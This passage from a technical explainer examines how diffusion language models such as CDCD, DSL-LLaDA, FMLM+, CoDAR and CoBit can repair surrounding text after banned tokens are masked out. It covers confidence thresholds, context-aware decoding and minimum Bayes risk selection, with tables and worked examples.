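A program could also pass the whole text, including the substitute, through the denoiser again to correct whatever doesn't fit. CDCD is a poor candidate for this because its translations often repeat or omit tokens, and Dieleman and colleagues suspect that the model never learned to recover from such errors.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DSL-LLaDA*, adapted the masked model LLaDA-8B to accept noisy vectors, and the adapted model can correct some wrong tokens. They tested it on texts in which they had replaced 10% of the tokens at random. In one pass, it restored 64.3% of the wrong tokens and left 99.0% of the correct ones unchanged. The original LLaDA restored 13.1% of the wrong tokens. A version trained on randomly replaced tokens restored 70.8% but also changed 18% of the correct ones.

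After a ban, however, restoring the original word would bring back the forbidden one, so the program would have to mask that word during repair too. The adapted model also tended to leave semantic and factual substitutions unchanged. It would probably accept "Water boils at 100 degrees Fahrenheit", which is the kind of error that most needs repair.

### Which words should the program keep?

Adding noise to every word except the substitute throws away good text along with bad. Agarwal, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Refinement*, describe a more selective loop. They use a flow map model called FMLM+, which they trained to treat any set of tokens as fixed:

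1. The model fills all the open positions, in as little as one jump from noise to text.
2. The program reads p_max, the highest token probability, at each of these positions.
3. It keeps every token whose p_max exceeds a threshold, 0.999 in the main tests. If too few qualify, it keeps the most confident ones.
4. It puts fresh noise at the remaining positions and repeats.

In this model p_max also measures the rounding error. The model outputs a list of probabilities at each position, and rounding replaces the list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The total change is

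rounding error = 2(1 − p_max)

because the top token's probability rises by 1 − p_max and the others fall by the same total. A threshold of 0.999 therefore keeps positions with a rounding error below 0.002.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that these probabilities reflect how well each token fits the whole draft, since the model produces all the tokens together. A masked model's confidence depends only on the tokens already fixed. They compared the two kinds of confidence by having FMLM+ write complete Sudoku grids from nothing. The table gives the share of valid grids by number of network runs:

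| Confidence based on | 3 runs | 9 runs | 27 runs | 81 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens already fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98.8% |
| The whole draft | 22.2% | 87.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% |

The loop solved 71% of hard Sudoku puzzles with four runs, while the best competing diffusion model solved 58% with 128 runs. The loop solved only 19% of school maths problems, compared with 54% to 63% for an autoregressive model. The largest of these models had about 170 million parameters.

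The experiments did not include a ban, which would make p_max ambiguous. Suppose the model gives "York" 98%, "Angeles" 1.9% and all other words 0.1% between them. If "York" is banned, the program could read three different values at this position:

| Value read | Probability | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| p_max before the ban ("York") | 98% | 0.04 |
| p_max after the ban ("Angeles") | 95% | 0.10 |
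| Original probability of "Angeles" | 1.9% | 1.96 |

The program should use the original probability of the token it writes, instead of p_max. The p_max from before the ban belongs to a word the program cannot write, and rescaling inflates the p_max from after the ban, as it did for London in the earlier example. By the same argument as before, the error for any token v is 2(1 − p_v), which here is close to the maximum of 2. At positions where the ban changes nothing, the probability of the written token is the original p_max.

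Even with the right value, the loop would tend to repair the wrong word. It would reject "Angeles" and, with a suitable threshold, keep "New", which had a high probability only because the model predicted that "York" would follow. It would then search for an allowed word to follow "New". This can work well. A model trained on more cities might produce "New Orleans", and a ban on "dogs" in "The dogs were barking" might lead to "puppies". In the two-city example, though, no allowed word goes with "New", and the loop can't replace "New" because it never releases a token it has kept.

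A version for bans should therefore also try the opposite repair. It would keep "Angeles" unchanged, put noise at the first position and check how probable "New" is there. Checking each word separately this way takes one denoiser run per word, though a graphics processor can handle many runs at once.

Fresh noise also helps. Reusing the original noise in each round lowered accuracy on the maths problems from 19.0% to 14.4%. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the model can then return to predictions the program has already rejected. After a ban, the original noise might similarly recreate the sentence built around the forbidden word. GRAFT, the method for inserting rare words, restarts from the same noise, but it is meant to change only a few words.

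The loop still guarantees that the output contains no banned tokens if the program masks them whenever it chooses which tokens to keep. Each round adds as few as one network run in a flow map model, but would add up to 200 in a model that needs 200 steps to produce a draft.

### Decoding with context

Another repair changes the rounding step itself. If a developer masks the banned tokens in *CoDAR*'s autoregressive decoder, the output still can't contain them, and the decoder can choose the words after a substitute to fit it.

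The decoder can adjust the words after the replacement but not the words before it. In the earlier example of "une voiture verte", it has already written "une" when the mask removes "voiture". If it then chooses "camion", which is masculine, it can still change "verte" to "vert", but the article stays feminine. The result, "une camion vert", has one agreement error instead of two. Beam search, which keeps several partial texts open, could recover "un" only if the vectors had given it a reasonable probability.

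Later words may not adapt either, because the vectors still reflect the original wording. Suppose "tea" has replaced "coffee" in "ground coffee beans". Suppose also that the text so far makes "leaves" 50 times as likely as "beans", but the vectors favour "beans" by 10,000 to 1. The combined odds are then 200 to 1 for "beans". If the vectors favoured "beans" by only 10 to 1, the combined odds would be 5 to 1 for "leaves".

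*CoDAR*'s decoder was trained on real texts, with a little noise added to the vectors so that it could tolerate diffusion errors. The earlier tokens and the vectors always came from the same text, so the training data never included a substitute that contradicted the vectors. *CoDAR*'s experiments did not include a ban, so they don't show whether the decoder would follow the earlier tokens or the vectors. In the test described earlier, ELF's decoder mostly followed the vector at each position.

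The generation results show that context improves decoding in general. The table covers texts of 512 tokens. Diversity is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, multiplied by the same shares for three- and four-word sequences. Temperature controls how randomly the decoder chooses.

| Text | Generative perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 16.75 | 0.2191 |
| Real text, encoded and decoded | 25.07 | 0.2282 |
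| Pure noise, decoded | 14.24 | 0.0380 |
| *CoDAR*, temperature 0 | 47.71 | 0.1660 |
| *CoDAR*, temperature 0.5 | 66.31 | 0.2670 |
| *CoDAR*, temperature 1 | 164.90 | 0.4842 |
| Linear decoder instead | 153.44 | 0.1238 |
| MDLM (masked diffusion) | 123.73 | 0.4784 |

The linear decoder has by far the lowest diversity of the models compared. Higher diversity is not always better, since real text scores only 0.2191. At that level, *CoDAR* has a perplexity between 50 and 66, far better than the linear decoder's. At MDLM's level of diversity, MDLM is more fluent than *CoDAR*.

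When such a decoder repairs a sentence after a ban, smooth output does not prove that the decoder kept the intended meaning. In the pure-noise row, the input vectors contained no information, yet the decoder still produced text that the judge model scored as less surprising than human writing.

The decoder recovered more of the original tokens from 768-dimensional vectors than from the 64-dimensional ones used here, but diffusion worked poorly on the larger vectors, and perplexity rose to 523.

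This repair needs no extra denoising, but a developer has to train the decoder first, and it has to run once for every token, in order. *CoDAR*'s decoder is about the size of GPT-2 Small and needed one pass through the training text.

### Models without an embedding table

In some recent models, a token ban can act only at a learned decoder. *Continuous diffusion language models* lists two from 2026, ELF and LDLM, whose embeddings depend on context. ELF mainly uses embeddings from a frozen pretrained network, while LDLM learns its own together with the denoiser. Neither model has a table for looking up the nearest allowed embedding.

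The denoiser cannot average allowed embeddings either. Dieleman points out that a model can predict a probability for every token in a vocabulary, but not for every possible contextual embedding. The developer can still guarantee that the output contains no banned tokens by masking them in the decoder's final choice.

Repair is harder here because the banned word has affected the vectors around it. Replacing the vector for "York" with one for "Angeles" leaves traces of "York" in the vector for "New". The program could encode the altered text again before adding noise, but the encoder would produce vectors for "New Angeles", a phrase that was very rare in its training data. Yang and Pan had a similar problem when they encoded half-finished texts during ELF's generation.

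CoBit, another 2026 model, represents each token as a string of bits. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens requires 16 bits per token. If the bits encode a banned token, the simplest fix is to flip the bit predicted with the least confidence. The new string may not encode a valid token, and even if it does, strings that differ by one bit don't necessarily represent related words.

*Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (Ollu and Komodakis, 2026) offers a possible way around this. Its version of CoBit generates, along with each token, a label for a cluster of tokens with similar embeddings. The program normally discards these labels at the end, but under a ban it could use them to pick a substitute from the same cluster. The clusters seem to carry useful information. At equal entropy, they lowered generative perplexity on one dataset from 73.6 to 49.4, and random clusters did not bring the same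 gains. A substitute from the right cluster would still be chosen late, and the other words might need repair as well.

### Choosing among several candidates

Diffusion models generate different texts from different starting noise, so a program can generate several candidates under the ban and choose one. Because every candidate has been through restricted rounding, the output guarantee holds whichever one the program chooses.

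Li and colleagues used a selection rule called minimum Bayes risk decoding. From a set S of candidates, the program picks the text w with the smallest average loss against the others:

(1/|S|) · Σ L(w, w′), with the sum over all w′ in S

The loss L can be negative BLEU, in which case the rule selects the sample that overlaps most with the others. A bad sample is usually unlike the others, so it isn't selected. Li and colleagues used the rule when Diffusion-LM filled in the missing middle sentence of a story. The model scored 7.1 on BLEU, compared with 6.7 for an autoregressive model trained for the task, and human ratings showed no significant difference between them. This is also evidence that a continuous model can write text to fit fixed surroundings, as regeneration requires.

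In translation, Dieleman and colleagues found that using the rule to choose among 100 candidates raised BLEU by 0.7 to 1.8 points over a single sample, across three language pairs and two model sizes. Ten candidates gave more than half of that gain in five of the six cases. Even with 100 candidates, CDCD scored below autoregressive models of the same size.

After a ban, choosing the candidate that agrees most with the others can select damaged text, because this rule removes accidental errors but favours an error that most candidates share. Suppose six of ten candidates are "New Angeles" and four are "Los Angeles", and the rule picks the candidate with the lowest average loss, where loss is the share of words that differ. "New Angeles" has an average loss of 0.2 and "Los Angeles" has 0.3, so the rule picks "New Angeles".

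A better rule would first choose among candidates that the ban did not change. The program would accept these same texts if it discarded every sample with a banned word. It would need to rank candidates, for instance with a separate language model, only if all of them contained substitutes. That model might detect "New Angeles" but could easily miss a fluent factual error.

The number of candidates needed depends on the probability the model gives the banned word. If New York has a probability of 60%, five independent candidates have a 92% chance of including at least one undamaged text. At 99%, the chance is only 5%, so the program would do better to use its extra runs to regenerate the surroundings in several ways and choose among the repaired versions.

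Computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates, though a graphics processor can generate many short texts together. Diffusion-LM took about a minute to produce 50 texts of 64 tokens with its full 2,000 steps. With *CoDAR*, a program could save time by decoding one set of vectors several times at a temperature above zero, but all of those candidates would come from vectors that the model had generated for the banned word.
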